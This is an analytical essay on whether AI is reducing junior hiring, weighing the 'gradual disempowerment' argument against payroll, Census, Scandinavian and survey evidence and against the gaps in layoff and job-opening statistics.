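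Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, suggests that AI makes human deliberation look slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more of it. People then get less practice at deciding, and eventually they can't contest what the systems decide. Each step is plausible in an office that has stopped training anyone. But Sahoo's conclusion that people become unable to contest decisions goes much further than these steps support. Organisations can rebuild lost skills at a cost, and they have a strong reason to if an unchecked system starts making expensive mistakes.

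The table separates these writers' argument from the premises a reader has to add to apply it to the current fall in junior hiring.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| People lose influence when institutions need their labour less | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Expected automation reduces investment in human skill | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Employers stop hiring juniors before they dismiss staff | Drago and Laine |
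| Fewer dismissals mean less political resistance | Inference |
| Fewer juniors mean fewer human decisions | Inference |
| The fall in junior hiring since 2022 is the start of the process | Inference |

The three inferences are the steps that bear most directly on the present. The last also depends on the disputed question of why junior posts went unfilled. If high interest rates were the cause, the unfilled posts are not evidence that employers need people less.

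### Votes and ownership

Someone who never gets a first office job still has a vote. Many people also own part of the companies that automate, through savings or a pension fund. If people influence institutions mainly as voters and owners, a fall in junior hiring reduces that influence only slightly, and governments can tax the gains from AI and share them out.

Defenders of the argument reply that votes and ownership depend partly on work. Most people save from their wages, so a generation shut out of good jobs will own less. Votes matter only if officials carry out the result, and a government that needed neither workers' taxes nor human officials would risk less by ignoring it. Defenders also point to the English aristocracy, which had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but missed out on most of the new wealth. They argue that redistribution only moves the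 problem from the economy to the state, since it assumes that the state will keep serving people who no longer pay for it. Kulveit calls answers of this kind "shell games".

This reply is persuasive about a distant future in which people contribute almost nothing, but weak about 2026, when governments still depend largely on taxes from human work and people still staff every civil service. Disempowerment would also require votes to lose their effect, and missing graduate posts do not show that they have.

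The reply also tends to confuse some people losing influence to others with humanity losing influence to machines. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, senior employment at AI-adopting firms kept growing while junior employment fell. If influence shifted as a result, it went from would-be recruits to managers, senior staff and shareholders. That may be unfair, and concentrated power is dangerous in itself, but humanity as a whole has not lost influence to machines. The agency score in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't show how influence is divided among people, so a society could score well even if a few hundred executives made most of the important choices.

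### Conflict and resistance

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out society's reaction. He mainly criticises the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In his reading, both include only feedback loops that make the danger worse and omit negative feedback, in which a growing harm provokes a response that limits it.

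A toy equation shows why the omission matters. Let L be the amount of influence that people have lost:

L next year = (1 + a − b) × L this year

Here a is the rate at which existing losses cause new ones, and b is the rate at which resistance reverses them. If a is 10% a year and b is 4%, the loss doubles in about 12 years, but if b rises to 12%, the loss shrinks. The premise that losses in economy, culture and state reinforce one another implies only that a is above zero. Disempowerment requires a to stay larger than b, and neither side of this debate has measured a or b.

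Jedlička argues mainly from history that b could be large. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. He adds that the workers now under threat are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers threatened by machines. He says Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss revolt but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

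Jedlička also expects institutions to diverge. The European Union has stronger worker protection than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over both AI and public debate, so he doubts that one smooth process will play out everywhere. People's expectations can also change the outcome. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development. The warning about gradual disempowerment may contribute to such a reaction, now that it has reached a general audience through coverage such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026).

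The criticism is right about the missing feedback, but resistance doesn't always succeed. The machine-breakers failed to stop the machines, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also accepts that suppressed unrest can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any unrest broke out. Kulveit and colleagues call for measures to protect human influence, which would make little sense if they thought the outcome was inevitable. Their argument is best read as a forecast of what happens if people don't respond in time, while Jedlička argues that people usually do respond.

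His reply is harder to defend for unfilled posts, because his historical examples involve workers who could see the machine that threatened their living, and a hiring cut gives people much less to react to. But he also argues that whom the public blames for layoffs matters more than whether AI causes them, and the same could be true of hiring. Graduates may blame AI for a poor job market that interest rates caused. Polls and legislation already show some resistance, and people can resist before economists agree on the cause.

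### How much human work has gone

A simpler objection is that institutions don't seem to need people less, since total employment in the ADP payroll sample kept growing. Workers aged 22 to 25 are under a tenth of that sample, so even if all of them were in exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall would be less than 2% of all employment.

A defender can answer that although entrants are few, a shortage of them spreads to older ages as the small cohorts grow older, as in Huetsch's thought experiment. But the shortage would take most of a working lifetime to reach every age, and would do so only if nobody enters later and other occupations don't grow. The payroll figures are what one would expect at the very start of this process, or if it weren't happening at all.

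### The pace of organisational change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think the speed of human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how fast society changes. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this view earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which argues that AI spreads slowly in fields where mistakes endanger people. Before a hospital can hand over diagnosis to a model that has passed a test, for instance, people have to settle who is liable, retrain staff and satisfy regulators.

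Slow change is compatible with an argument about gradual disempowerment, and a slow loss may be harder to notice. Two other parts of Kapoor and colleagues' position weaken the argument more. First, while people remain the bottleneck, institutions still depend on human judgement, so the implicit pressure that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing is still there. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If that gap persists, AI could take over much routine junior work while people keep making the most important decisions.

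Hiring may be an exception to the slow pace. A company has to reorganise before AI can run a department, but a manager can leave a post empty immediately. Anticipatory disinvestment depends only on what managers expect, so it could happen years before any real change in how the work is done. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat existing jobs and professions as fixed, so they wouldn't necessarily defend junior posts as they are. They want institutions to reform so that they keep serving their purpose, which for employers might mean finding a new way to train beginners once the routine work has gone.

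### The links that need evidence

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* acknowledges that there is no agreement about how serious the danger is or what anyone could do about it, and calls for more work on the question. The argument about unfilled posts depends on three links that researchers can examine now.

The first is visibility. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control in military uses of AI might go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. It adds that gradual disempowerment still has no formal definition, so nobody can say what to look for, and suggests that studies following the same systems over time might catch it early. Civilian hiring is easier to observe than military command, but only if someone counts the posts employers stop offering.

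Jedlička's objection succeeds if people organise politically against a loss of jobs that involves few dismissals, but it is much weaker if they organise only after layoffs.

The remaining link is human capacity to decide. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that a firm which stops hiring juniors will later have fewer people with mature judgement. But headcount is a poor guide to who actually decides. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes human-AI teams that outcompete people working without AI even though the human's perceptions or values have become distorted. A firm could therefore lose human judgement with every post filled. It could also leave many junior posts empty without losing any judgement for years, if those posts only involved preparing material for someone else's decision.

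## Did hiring fall, or did departures rise?

An occupation can lose young workers because employers hire fewer of them or because more of them leave. Only a drop in hiring fits the claim that employers are leaving posts unfilled. If employers were dismissing juniors after a few months, or letting trainees' contracts lapse, the loss would be a form of layoff.

The ADP payroll study and the study of AI-adopting firms both attribute the loss of jobs to reduced hiring, while the Danish study found no difference in hires or departures between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't. But the ADP data cover only the company's own clients, and the LinkedIn data used in the study of AI-adopting firms cover only people who keep a profile there. Government records cover nearly all private employers, but they can support either answer, depending on how one counts jobs that last only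 a few weeks.

### Hires in the Census Bureau's records

*You're (not) Hired*, by Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau, uses administrative records that match workers to employers. The bureau publishes totals from these records as the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which count employment, hires and separations by age, industry and state. The indicators don't include occupations, so a bank's receptionists and its traders both count as working in an exposed industry. Tucker ranks each combination of industry and state by AI exposure and follows workers aged 22 to 24.

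After statistical adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12% over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries held steady. Hiring of young people dropped immediately and stayed low, which Tucker identifies as the main cause of the loss. Greater exposure was associated with weaker hiring in most sectors.

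Tucker also looks separately at backfill hires and at job gains, which are hires that add to a firm's headcount. Both fell abruptly for young workers when ChatGPT appeared, relative to older workers in the same industries. The indicators infer this split from headcounts and do not record whether a recruit took over a leaver's work. If a firm hires five young people in a quarter and ends it with two more than it started with, two of the hires count as job gains and three as backfills. Backfills can also fall because fewer people quit, which leaves fewer posts to refill. The comparison with older workers removes that problem only if quits fell equally in both age groups.

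By early 2025 the hiring rate of young workers in exposed industries had largely recovered. But the rate is hires divided by employment, and Tucker attributes the recovery to the smaller number of young people employed. The hypothetical occupation described earlier shows how the rate can recover even when the number of hires does not. Before the cut, its employers hired 150 people a year for a young workforce of 478, a rate of 31%. The cut to 90 hires lowered the rate to 19%. Four years later only 287 young workers were left, so the same 90 hires came to 31% again.

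Such a sudden drop is hard to attribute to firms' actual use of AI, though it would fit Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, in which firms expect to automate later. Tucker also finds some evidence that employment, hiring and separations had already begun to shift around the start of the pandemic, and mentions remote work and rising education as possible reasons. Interest rates seem to have played a smaller part. Tucker estimates that monetary policy shocks up to 2023 may account for as much as a quarter of the relative fall in employment by mid-2025, or about 3 of the 12 points, but finds no sign that they explain why hires fell so quickly.

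### How short jobs change the answer

Meng and Chen use the same indicators, with data to the end of 2025, and get results that at first seem to contradict Tucker's. They compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, in the most exposed fifth of industries and in all others. Hires and separations together reduced the relative employment of young workers in exposed industries by 0.237 log points, or about 21%. But hires and separations can be counted in two ways with these indicators, and the share of the loss attributed to each differs greatly between the two.

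| Method | Due to hires | Due to separations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full count: every hire and every separation | −0.046 | −0.191 | −0.237 |
| Quarter-end count: hires still employed when the quarter ends, and separations of people employed when it began | −0.148 | −0.089 | −0.237 |

In the full count, higher separations account for about four fifths of the loss, and the estimated contribution of lower hiring is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In the quarter-end count, lower hiring accounts for more than three fifths of the loss.

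The whole difference comes from people who start and leave within the same quarter. Suppose a firm begins a quarter with ten young workers. Three of them leave, and the firm hires four people, one of whom leaves before the quarter ends. A year later, the firm again begins a quarter with ten young workers, three of whom leave, and again hires four people, but two of the new hires leave before the quarter ends.

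| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hires | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All separations | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Hires still there at the end | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Separations among the original ten | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Young workers at the end | 10 | 9 | −1 |

The firm has one fewer young worker in the second year. The drop appears as an extra departure in the full count and as a missing hire in the quarter-end count. Both are correct, because the full count includes a recruit who joins and leaves within the quarter as one hire and one separation, while the quarter-end count omits that recruit.

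In Meng and Chen's data, these short jobs add 0.102 to the contribution of hires and subtract the same amount from the contribution of separations. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.22. It also doesn't show that employers have begun to let recruits go sooner, because a change in starting dates could alter the split without changing how long anyone stays. For example, a ten-week contract that starts in early January ends by the end of March, so it counts as a short job. If the same contract starts in March, it runs into May and counts as a lasting hire in one quarter and an ordinary separation in the next.

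For the question of unfilled posts, the quarter-end count is the more useful of the two. A rise in six-week temporary posts shouldn't offset a loss of permanent accountancy jobs for graduates. The quarter-end count would mislead if firms were hiring graduates for permanent jobs and dismissing them within weeks. Monthly data make that mistake less likely, because only much shorter jobs could be missed. The ADP study counts workers monthly and also traces the gap to hiring, which is a good reason to prefer the explanation that hiring fell in the United States.

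Separations still contribute 0.089 in the quarter-end count, which is clearly different from zero. This could happen even if fewer young people left exposed jobs, as long as departures fell more elsewhere. For example, if the quarterly departure rate fell from 20% to 18% in exposed industries and from 20% to 15% elsewhere, departures would lower relative employment in exposed industries.

Much of the apparent conflict with Tucker disappears when Meng and Chen leave out older workers and compare young people in exposed industries with young people in others. By early 2025, the number of lasting hires had fallen about 18% more in exposed industries than in others. The number of separations had also fallen about 15% more, and the separation rate was nearly the same in both groups.

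### Whether employers singled out the young

A fall in hiring could mean that employers cut junior recruitment in particular, or that they cut recruitment at every age. Meng and Chen's hiring rates favour the second explanation. Relative to each age group's normal rate, hiring in exposed industries fell no more for young workers than for those aged 35 to 44, and Meng and Chen estimate that it fell somewhat less.

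Cutting hiring by the same percentage for all ages would still shrink the young group faster. Suppose firms in an exposed industry normally hire the equivalent of 20% of their young staff and 6% of their older staff each quarter. If they cut all hiring by 25%, the hiring rate falls by 5 percentage points for the young group and 1.5 for the older group.

This weakens the argument that the age gap must come from something specific to junior work, but doesn't refute it, because the shrinking young workforce also inflates these hiring rates. Tucker also found a sudden break relative to older workers, which suggests a cut aimed at the young. The two results are hard to combine, and we can't tell from the quarterly totals which better reflects what employers decided.

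### The recessions of 2001 and 2008–09

Meng and Chen also apply their exposure ranking to two earlier recessions and the years just after them, using the 21 states with data for all three periods. The table shows changes in the logarithm of employment, so −0.10 is a fall of about 10%.

| | 2001 recession and after | 2008–09 recession and after | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
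| Young workers, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older workers, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older workers, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

Generative AI did not exist in 2001 or 2008, yet young workers in the same industries fell behind by about as much as they have since 2022. The size of the recent gap is therefore poor evidence that AI caused it. The quarter-end count for 2001 is also very similar to the recent one. Hires contributed −0.143 then and −0.148 now, and separations −0.087 then and −0.089 now. In 2008–09, by contrast, separations contributed much more than hires. The 2001 recession followed the collapse of the dot-com boom, so the resemblance fits the view that the current episode is another slump in technology and office work. But the ADP gap persists when technology firms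 are excluded, which limits the comparison.

Employment of older workers in exposed industries fell in both recessions, but since 2022 it has been flat or slightly higher. Employment outside those industries has grown for both younger and older workers. A recession can produce a gap of this size, but this time the gap opened without a general fall in employment.

Meng and Chen tested how unusual −0.178 is by calculating the same triple difference for 30 overlapping three-year periods between 2004 and 2019, excluding the recession. The middle 95% of results ran from −0.084 to +0.083, so −0.178 is well outside the normal range. Short jobs also contributed more than they did in those periods, as they had in both recessions. In effect, young people in exposed industries have faced recession conditions since 2022 that most other workers haven't.

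Another of their tests casts doubt on whether AI exposure is the right way to describe the affected industries. They shuffled the exposure labels among industries 999 times to see how often chance alone would produce so large a gap. It almost never did when they shuffled across the whole economy, but about 12% of shuffles did when they swapped labels only within broad sectors, such as between two branches of finance. The loss may therefore have more to do with an industry's sector than with how exposed the industry is compared with others in that sector. Tucker finds the link in most sectors, which suggests that exposure does matter within them, though an effect can run in the same direction in many sectors and still be too weak to pass this test.

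Meng and Chen chose the recession comparison after seeing their main results and did not formally test whether the three gaps are equal. Gaps of similar size could also have different causes.

### Sweden, Finland and France

Swedish employers report everyone on their payroll to the tax authority each month, so researchers can see who joins and leaves across the entire workforce without relying on one payroll company. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) compares the most exposed quarter of occupations with the rest within the same employer, as the early versions of the ADP study did.

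Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations barely changed relative to other occupations until the end of 2023. It had fallen by 2.9% in relative terms by early 2024, and by 5.5% by the first half of 2025. This gradual decline fits the spread of AI through companies better than the immediate break Tucker reports. Workers aged 26 to 30 followed a similar path, with a gap of 4.9% by 2025, so the loss extends beyond people in their first jobs.

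In an article for ProMarket, Lodefalk and colleagues report that the change in separations among the youngest group was about a quarter as large as the change in hires. They conclude that employers were hiring fewer people and not replacing some of those who left. Employers also became more likely to have no young workers in exposed jobs. The gap between exposed and other jobs on this measure grew from about 9 percentage points in early 2022 to 13 points in early 2025. A small firm that does not replace its only junior payroll administrator would add to this gap.

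Under Swedish law, redundancies generally follow a last-in-first-out rule, which could create an age gap even without AI. Lodefalk and colleagues list this among the other possible explanations. But if firms were applying the rule on a large scale, young workers' separations should have changed much more than they did. The rule may also make employers reluctant to hire people whom they might struggle to select for redundancy later. In that case, the Swedish split between hires and separations would partly reflect the law and might not appear in countries where dismissal is easier.

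The Swedish estimates have other weaknesses. The researchers don't know which employers adopted AI. The gap between exposed and other jobs also moved by up to 1.6% in the years before ChatGPT, depending on the age group. The average fall of 1.0% for the youngest group since then would therefore be unremarkable on its own, but the 5.5% fall by 2025 is much harder to dismiss as noise.

Kauhanen and Rouvinen find no comparable fall in Finland with a very similar method. Lodefalk and colleagues tested whether Finland's different mix of jobs could explain this by adjusting the Swedish data to match it, but their result barely changed. The contrast might be due to faster adoption of AI in Sweden, or to Finnish vocational training that steers young people into less exposed jobs. It is evidence against treating a high exposure score as enough to predict fewer junior jobs.

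The French evidence supports the hiring account more directly. According to Meng and Chen, Palladino and colleagues (2026) studied permanent contracts and found fewer hires and fewer terminations among young workers in highly exposed jobs. If fewer contracts were ending, departures can't have caused a decline. However, many young people in France start on fixed-term contracts, and a study of permanent contracts would miss any fixed-term ones that employers stopped renewing.

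### Where new workers come from

Household surveys track the same people over several months, so they show what someone was doing before joining a firm, which employer records don't always show. In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas use one such survey, the Current Population Survey, to follow Americans aged 20 to 24.

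Atkinson and Yamco find that young people in exposed occupations became no more likely to move from a job into unemployment, which is strong evidence against a wave of layoffs. Young people who were already unemployed also found work at rates much like those of other groups. The change was among people entering the workforce, such as students looking for a first job. The share who went straight into a highly exposed occupation, instead of starting out unemployed, fell by more than 3 percentage points after November 2023. Atkinson and Yamco say past business cycles do not show the same pattern.

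Their samples are so small that they have to average twelve months at a time. Meng and Chen used later data, up to September 2026, to look at moves from any kind of non-employment into the most exposed fifth of occupations. The entry rate of people aged 22 to 25 rose by 1% relative to older workers, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 28% to a rise of 31%, so the survey is too small to confirm or rule out a large drop in entry. Their data also don't track who is still studying, so they can't separate people whom employers turned away from those who stayed longer at university.

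Among workers of all ages, the problem again seems to be getting hired. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) group people by the AI exposure of their occupation and by how often job postings in their field ask for AI skills. Since large language models arrived, the chance of finding a job has fallen more for people who score high on both measures than for others, while their chance of losing a job has changed about as much as everyone else's. They also switch employers less often than before. Slower hiring in exposed work therefore affects experienced people who want to change jobs as well as beginners, which fits the hiring rates in Meng and Chen's data.

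Ahn and Carollo, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, report recent signs that these workers' job prospects are recovering. They suggest that employers may have become less uncertain about the economy or about what AI can do. If the recovery lasts and includes the youngest workers, it would support the view that firms were waiting to hire over the view that AI has permanently replaced junior staff.

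New graduates offer a cleaner test because most have no established career job to lose, so a fall in their employment has to come mainly from reduced hiring. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that among graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

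Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed makes the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. The two studies can both be right, because Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers graduates of every subject, and a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, though on lower pay.

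However, slow hiring is not necessarily due to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) identifies a low hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties but finds no large AI-related job losses in high-tech industries.

### Records that follow the post

The evidence points more to a fall in hiring than to a rise in departures, but none of these sources shows what an employer did after a particular junior left. Meng and Chen list the data researchers would need. To identify a hiring freeze, researchers need each firm's vacancies and recruits' start dates. To identify posts left unfilled, they need to know what the employer decided after each departure. To find out whether juniors' jobs are ending sooner, they need the reason for each departure, the length of each job and whether the employer renewed fixed-term contracts.

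A useful dataset would follow the post as well as the person. When a junior accountant left, it would show whether the manager asked for a replacement, whether the company agreed, at what grade it advertised the job, and how long the next person stayed. Researchers could then distinguish between the main possibilities, such as a fall in hiring and a rise in departures. Many large companies already hold much of this information in their personnel systems, where managers have to request approval to refill a post.

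| What changed | Junior departures | Share of departures refilled | New junior posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers leave posts unfilled | Steady | Falls | Steady |
| Employers open fewer new posts | Steady | Steady | Fall |
| Employers end juniors' jobs sooner | Rise | Steady | Steady |
| Juniors stay longer in their jobs | Fall | Steady | Steady |

Without such records, it is easy to confuse posts left unfilled with juniors who stay longer, because both reduce backfill hiring, but only unfilled posts reduce the number of jobs. With exact start and end dates, researchers would also not have to decide how to treat short jobs that fall between two quarterly counts.

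To connect any of this to AI, the records would need to show when each firm or department began using it, with that date fixed before the hiring decisions. Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub Copilot had data close to this for technical staff at large companies. The same test for accountants, paralegals and customer service staff would be much more informative than another comparison of exposure scores. If firms refilled a smaller share of junior departures after adopting AI, while similar firms that had not yet adopted it kept refilling theirs, it would be hard to blame interest rates or a general shortage of openings.

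## What employment statistics miss when posts go unfilled

No official US statistic tracks a post after the person in it leaves. Suppose a junior analyst resigns from a bank to join a rival, and the bank drops the post. The graduate the bank would have hired stays at university for a master's degree instead. The table shows what the main indicators record in this case.

| Indicator | What it counts | What it shows here |
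|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | People without a job who are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks | No change, because the graduate is studying |
| Layoffs and discharges | Dismissals | No change, because the analyst resigned |
| Advance layoff notices | Closures and large layoffs | No change |
| Job openings | Posts for which an employer is recruiting | No change |
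| Separations | Everyone who leaves an employer | One resignation, the same as if the bank had hired a replacement |
| Payroll employment | Filled jobs | One job fewer at the bank and one more at the rival |

### Unemployment and people who never start looking

The effect of a hiring cut on the unemployment rate depends on what people do when they don't get a job. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young people, 700 have jobs, 60 are looking for one and 240 are doing neither, mostly because they are studying. Employers then offer 50 fewer junior posts.

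| What the 50 people do | Unemployment rate | Share with a job |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 7.9% | 70% |
| All look for work | 14.5% | 65% |
| Half look for work, half stay in education | 11.6% | 65% |
| All stay in education | 8.5% | 65% |
| All find other jobs | 7.9% | 70% |

The same cut in hiring could nearly double the unemployment rate or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the people who aren't hired keep looking for work. The share of young people with a job is a better guide because it falls either way, but it doesn't change when they take a different kind of job instead. In the ADP payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs has offset most of what young people lost in exposed ones, so neither measure would show much of the change in office hiring.

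### Layoffs, openings and advertisements

Layoffs can even fall when employers stop hiring. New recruits are usually more likely to lose their jobs than established staff, so a firm that hires fewer of them has fewer people to dismiss.

Advance notices cover only large layoffs. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of layoffs that affect at least 50 workers at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). New York's version covers employers with at least 50 employees. An employer that shrank from 1,000 workers to 809 over four years by hiring less, like the occupation in the earlier example, would never have to file a notice.

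The official count of job openings includes only posts for which an employer is actively recruiting, so it omits any that a manager has put on hold. The underlying survey counts openings on the last business day of the month, so an opening disappears from the count in the same way whether the employer fills it or gives up on it. Comparing openings with hires helps to tell the two apart, but the survey doesn't break either down by age or occupation.

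In a letter described by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), senators asked for some of this detail. They want the survey to collect the occupations and wages of people who join and leave employers, and to ask how many hires, postings and layoffs relate directly to a business's use of AI. The answers could show that banks were hiring fewer analysts, but not how many analyst posts they had dropped, because the senators didn't ask for a count of dropped posts.

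Online postings are more detailed and up to date, but an advertisement costs little and doesn't commit an employer to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Wiles and Horton (2025) on how generative AI can lead employers to post jobs they have less intention of filling. If 1,000 advertisements used to produce 600 hires, and employers now place 1,200 but fill only 540, postings have risen 20% while hiring has fallen 10%.

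New York Fed researchers found that postings for more and less exposed jobs stopped diverging after 2023, and they treat this as evidence against gradual displacement by AI. But if employers in exposed fields were also the first to use AI to write advertisements, their postings would have held up better than their hiring. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility is a reason to trust payrolls over postings when they disagree.

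### Estimating hires that never happened

A hire that an employer decides against leaves no record, so researchers have to estimate it:

missing hires = expected hires − actual hires

Payroll data can show exactly how many people were hired, but the number expected depends on the comparison used. Suppose employers in an exposed occupation hired 1,000 young people in 2022 and 800 in 2026. Compared with 2022, 200 hires are missing. If the comparison is with young people in other jobs, and their hiring grew by 5%, the expected number is 1,050 and 250 hires are missing. If it is with older workers in the same occupation, and their hiring fell by 15%, the expected number is 850 and only 50 are missing.

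Each of these comparisons can distort the estimate. Comparing young workers with older colleagues removes the effect of a slump across the whole occupation, but it also removes part of AI's effect if AI reduces demand for older workers too. Comparing them with young people in other jobs removes the effect of a slump in youth hiring, but it exaggerates the loss if those jobs grew because graduates who couldn't find exposed jobs moved into them. The ADP study reports both an 11% fall and a 19% shortfall for young workers in exposed jobs because the two figures use different comparisons.

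### How large an effect a household survey can detect

Household surveys record people's age and occupation, which avoids some of the gaps in employer surveys, but their samples are small. The Current Population Survey contacts about 60,000 households a month and roughly two thirds respond, providing data on roughly 45,000 people with jobs. If 7% of them are aged 22 to 25, and a fifth of that group work in the most exposed jobs, one month's sample contains about 2,520 young workers in other jobs and 630 in exposed jobs, or about a dozen per state.

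Suppose a researcher calculates the ratio between the two groups in one month and again in another month a few years later. If the survey were a simple random sample, the standard error of the change in the logarithm of that ratio would be

√[2 × (1/630 + 1/2,520)] ≈ 0.063

A real change has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.176, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. That means young people's employment in exposed jobs would have to fall by about 16% relative to other jobs. A real fall of 5% would be statistically significant only about one time in eight.

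Averaging over a year lowers the threshold, but by less than twelve independent months would, because the survey interviews each household for four months in a row and most people keep the same job from month to month. Twelve independent months would lower it to about 5%. If a year of answers is worth only four independent months, the threshold is about 8%. The survey's clustered sample would raise all these figures somewhat, as would adding a comparison with older workers. A survey of this size could therefore miss a loss that would matter a great deal to new graduates.

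Meng and Chen run into this problem with data up to September 2026. When they add up workers nationally, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations falls by about 12% relative to other jobs and to workers aged 30 to 49, although the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changes. When they instead weight each combination of occupation, state and month in which the survey found workers equally, the fall is 2%, which they can't distinguish from zero.

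The second method measures something different, because it gives a tiny occupation in Wyoming as much weight as software development in California. It is also unreliable with small samples. It uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so it drops any combination of occupation and state in which the survey finds no young workers, even if it finds none because employers stopped hiring them. The smaller estimate is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

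With 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, the ADP sample is roughly a hundred times as large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the official alternatives either don't collect the necessary details or aren't precise enough. Even with this many workers, the standard error on their 18-point gap between the most and least exposed jobs is 3.6 points, presumably because occupations grow at different rates for many reasons. More workers per occupation wouldn't reduce that variation or make ADP's clients more typical of American employers.

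### New York's question on layoff notices

Some governments have tried asking employers directly whether technology contributed to layoffs. Since March 2025, New York's layoff notice form has had a checkbox for technological innovation or automation, and employers that tick it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, also reports that no notices cited AI in the year after the change.

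If each of 160 companies independently had a 2% chance of ticking the box, the chance that none would tick it would be 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 4%, so the actual rate was probably below 2%. The share of layoffs in which AI played a part could still be much higher, because ticking the box brings employers no benefit and may bring bad publicity. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) quotes a Bloomberg interview in which the head of a human resources software company warned of "real reputational risk" in blaming AI for a layoff.

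Employers may also be unsure what the question means. Gutstein and Uddin describe the checkbox as mandatory in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (2025). But Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, thinks the state still needs to clarify what counts and whether employers have to answer. A company that reorganises a department, buys an AI tool and loses a client in the same year can leave the box empty and believe it has answered honestly.

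Connecticut introduced a similar rule in October 2026, and California's takes effect in July 2027. The California law leaves the size thresholds for notices unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so it won't make employers report posts they leave unfilled. But it orders the state's employment department to study how AI affects hiring, which could include unfilled posts if the department chose to ask about them.

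### Challenger's tally of announced cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the total at 692,510 from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Giella reports that employers attributed 142,393 of these cuts, or 21%, to AI, compared with 54,694 a year earlier.

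The share of job cuts attributed to AI rose from under 5% to 21%, partly because the total number of cuts shrank. The 2025 total included roughly 300,000 government cuts, and government cuts fell by 92% in 2026. If we exclude them and assume that few cited AI, the share rose from about 6% to 21%. That is still a large increase, but at January's rate of 1.6 million layoffs and discharges a month, the cuts attributed to AI would be less than 1% of all layoffs and discharges over eleven months.

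The monthly figures are erratic. Employers had attributed 112,713 job cuts to AI by the end of July, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). They attributed another 20,992 to AI in November alone, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), but only 8,688 in August, September and October combined. AI's effect on work is unlikely to have nearly stopped for three months and then resumed, so the tally probably depends heavily on when a few large companies make announcements.

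Employers can also overstate or understate AI's role when they explain job cuts. A company with weak sales may blame AI so that investors see the cuts as part of a plan to modernise. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data do not show AI replacing workers en masse. A company that fears anger from staff or customers can instead cite restructuring or economic conditions, even if AI made the cut possible.

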